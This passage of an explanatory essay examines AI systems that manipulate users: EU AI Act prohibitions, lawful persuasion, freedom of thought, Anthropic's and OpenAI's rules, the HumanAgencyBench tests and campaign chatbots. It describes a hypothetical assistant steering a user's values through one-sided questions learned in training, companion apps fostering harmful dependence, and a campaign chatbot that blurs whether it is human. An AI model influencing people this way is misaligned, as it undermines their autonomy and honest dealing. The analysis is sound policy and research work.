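Point (b) makes it easier to protect children, because nobody has to prove that the system impaired their judgement. The Commission warns that services designed to keep children dependent may also shape their values and beliefs, but the prohibition still requires significant harm. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may violate point (a). The Commission would probably prohibit a companion app that made users so emotionally dependent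 that some became suicidal. It would permit an appealing, engaging app that caused no serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. The Commission describes this as giving people relevant and accurate information, being open about the system's aims, and letting them weigh the arguments and choose freely. Appeals to emotion are allowed. If an assistant told Ruth it thought she was neglecting her parents and gave honest reasons, it would be persuading her lawfully.

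The Commission also suggests that persuasion benefits both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Who benefits is a poor test of manipulation, because an honest charity asks donors to accept a loss for someone else's sake, and a manipulative friend may have the other person's interests at heart.

Consent works better, as another of the Commission's examples illustrates. A language-learning program openly uses subliminal techniques on people who have freely agreed to them, and this is not manipulation. The users have a higher-order preference because they have decided how they want to be influenced. Ruth made no such decision about her assistant's questions, so the assistant's influence does not fit the description of lawful persuasion. But it may not be prohibited either, because the prohibition does not cover hidden influence that causes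 no significant harm.

Other laws cover some of that gap. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so it might apply if the assistant had steered Ruth into buying an expensive subscription. That law is less suited to a change in how much she cares about strangers. Data protection law may also help, because it takes into account whether automated profiling has a "significant effect" on people. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that political profiling could have such an effect on citizens without causing the significant harm that the AI Act requires.

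### Enforcement so far

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and it described enforcement as highly scattered. An Irish bill, for example, would divide enforcement of the prohibitions among several bodies, including the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

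The Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That presumably includes ChatGPT and Claude. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, one set about the safety and security of models and how companies monitor them after release, and the other about copyright and training data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on another matter. Neither the requests nor that matter was specifically about manipulating users.

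Two new prohibitions in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can break the new rules if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards. The rules do not separately require significant harm.

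Lawmakers could write a similar rule requiring developers to test for manipulation and take precautions against it. Officials would then not have to decide whether Ruth was better or worse off. The rule would still be harder to enforce than one about forbidden images, because manipulated values, unlike most such images, can't be recognised just by looking at them.

### The right to freedom of thought

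International human rights law protects what people think even when no serious harm is involved. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for example by stopping a church procession on a motorway to protect public safety. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, held in 1993 that they may not restrict freedom of thought itself. Even an emergency would not justify punishing someone for their faith. Article 19 also protects the right to hold opinions without interference.

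In the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion includes the freedom to change one's religion or belief. It therefore does not protect people from changing their minds, and it covers both Irene's decision to leave and Marta's decision to stay.

Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed in a 2021 report to the General Assembly that the right to freedom of thought has four parts. People need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and governments should foster conditions in which people can think freely. The third part is the most relevant to AI, but it depends on which alterations are permissible. Shaheed discussed whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed and how unequal the parties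 were in power. His report is an independent expert's view and does not bind governments.

Lawyers disagree about whether the right to freedom of thought covers persuasion by machines. The right is absolute, so courts cannot weigh an interference against the reasons for it, as they usually do with other rights. If every unnoticed influence counted as an interference, a good deal of advertising, teaching and flattery would violate human rights, whatever its benefits. Some would therefore limit the right to extreme cases, such as brainwashing or forcing drugs on someone to change her beliefs. Others, including the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, argue that it should also protect people from digital systems that infer and manipulate what they think.

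The narrow reading would exclude almost everything a chatbot does in conversation. A broader reading needs a threshold, and setting one reopens the dispute over what counts as manipulation. The covenant binds governments, not companies, so Ruth could not simply sue the developer under it. She would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her. For now, the right supports the case for laws that protect how people form their views, but it is too vague to settle a complaint like hers.

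### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Some AI developers have written stricter rules for their own assistants. The companies can revise these rules, which describe intended behavior and are not evidence of how the assistants actually behave.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

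Under the constitution, Claude should also protect people's epistemic autonomy, their ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves. It should offer balanced views where relevant, be wary of promoting its own, and avoid encouraging forms of dependence that people would not endorse on reflection. There are exceptions, such as when a user asks for a one-sided essay, because Claude is then not sincerely asserting what it writes. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict and customise it, but they may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for example by inventing a deadline. If a user wants help manipulating somebody else, Claude should decide based on the likely harm, because its honesty rules cover only its own statements.

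In the versions of its Model Spec published in 2025, OpenAI forbids the assistant from ever steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints while omitting others, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. Users can still ask for persuasive writing. The assistant may write political arguments for a broad audience, but not ones that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

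Both companies are trying to protect how people form their views, and neither company's rule requires harm. OpenAI's rule more directly describes what Ruth's assistant did, since it mentions selective emphasis. But the assistant asked those questions because training had rewarded them, and it is unclear whether that counts as having its own agenda.

Anthropic's disclosure test is useful because people can apply it without defining manipulation. The test is whether the assistant could have told Ruth, "I keep asking about your parents because it keeps you talking." She would probably have been annoyed, which suggests that something was wrong. But the test depends on the assistant explaining its own behavior accurately, which it may be unable to do for a habit it learned in training. Disclosure also does not excuse everything, since an assistant could admit that it was trying to make Ruth feel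 guilty and still be exploiting a weakness.

### Testing whether assistants respect unusual values

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support people's control over their own lives, including avoiding value manipulation. For this test, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users who had to choose between a very unusual value they held and a conventional benefit such as money. Another AI model marked the assistants' replies, deducting points for faults on a set list. Assistants scored well if they accepted the unusual value and helped the user act on it, and badly if they steered the user towards the conventional benefit.

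The average score was 42.1%, the highest of the six behaviours. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. Anthropic's averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although its models did best overall. These percentages are average marks, so they do not mean that Claude manipulated three users out of four. The study tested models that Anthropic released before it published its January 2026 constitution, so it does not measure how well Claude follows that text.

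The scores may not measure manipulation very well. Suppose a woman has two job offers and wants the one from a company called Otto because she loves palindromes, but the other pays £10,000 more. An assistant that mentions the money and suggests she reconsider would steer her towards the conventional benefit. But a good friend might do the same, and both developers' rules allow an assistant to offer honest, relevant reasons. To that extent, the test measures whether assistants defer to people's present values, rather than whether they influence those values fairly. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that scores were higher here because supporting the user in this test is much the same as following instructions.

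They deliberately chose odd values because political and religious values can affect other people's welfare, and the assistants' safety filters might have distorted the results. But nobody knows whether an assistant that respects a love of palindromes would also respect Marta's faith. Each test also used only a single message, so it could not detect an assistant asking pleasant, one-sided questions over a year.

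Human judges did not provide a clear standard either. When 468 people rated some of the replies across the six behaviours, their agreement with one another was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The AI judge agreed somewhat better with their average rating, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues sensibly warn developers against treating the scores as a target. A developer could raise an assistant's score on value manipulation by training it never to question what users want, but the assistant would then be useless to someone like Ruth when she needed to hear the other side.

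### Campaign chatbots and disclosure

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, which gives a practical test of what disclosure can achieve. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, but CBS News reports that most American states have no such requirement for campaign texts.

One Democratic firm, Vector Political, said it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. It trained its chatbots in deep canvassing, a technique based on long, sympathetic listening. When a campaign wants to persuade voters, the chatbot connects what they say about their lives to the candidate or cause. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour.

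When CBS News tried a demonstration chatbot from another company, Convos.ai, the chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which a voter could easily take to mean a person. When asked whether it was a campaign worker, it answered that it was a digital assistant. The company's system also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign). Campaigns receive these scores and can read the conversations.

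Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, said his campaign told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot. About 400 of the 23,000 people it contacted had a conversation anyway. Such campaigns probably have little effect on most voters, who ignore the texts, but they may have more effect on the few who talk at length.

Santalucia described a woman who texted with one of his firm's chatbots for 30 to 45 minutes and then told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism. She said she had never told anyone before and had decided to "let somebody in". Santalucia was watching the exchange as it happened, and she may not have known that a person could be reading. By his account, the chatbot had told her at the start that it was a digital assistant, so a law requiring only that disclosure would have changed nothing.

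A better rule would require a campaign to disclose who is paying for the chatbot, whether it is trying to change the voter's mind, and who will see her answers and any score. OpenAI's ban on exploiting a particular person's characteristics may also apply to a chatbot that uses what a voter tells it in confidence to argue for a candidate. Under Anthropic's test, the question would be whether the chatbot could tell her that it wanted her story partly to help win her vote.

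Fuller disclosure might not make the chatbots much less persuasive. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. But voters would know what they were agreeing to before they confided in a campaign, and could change the subject or not reply.
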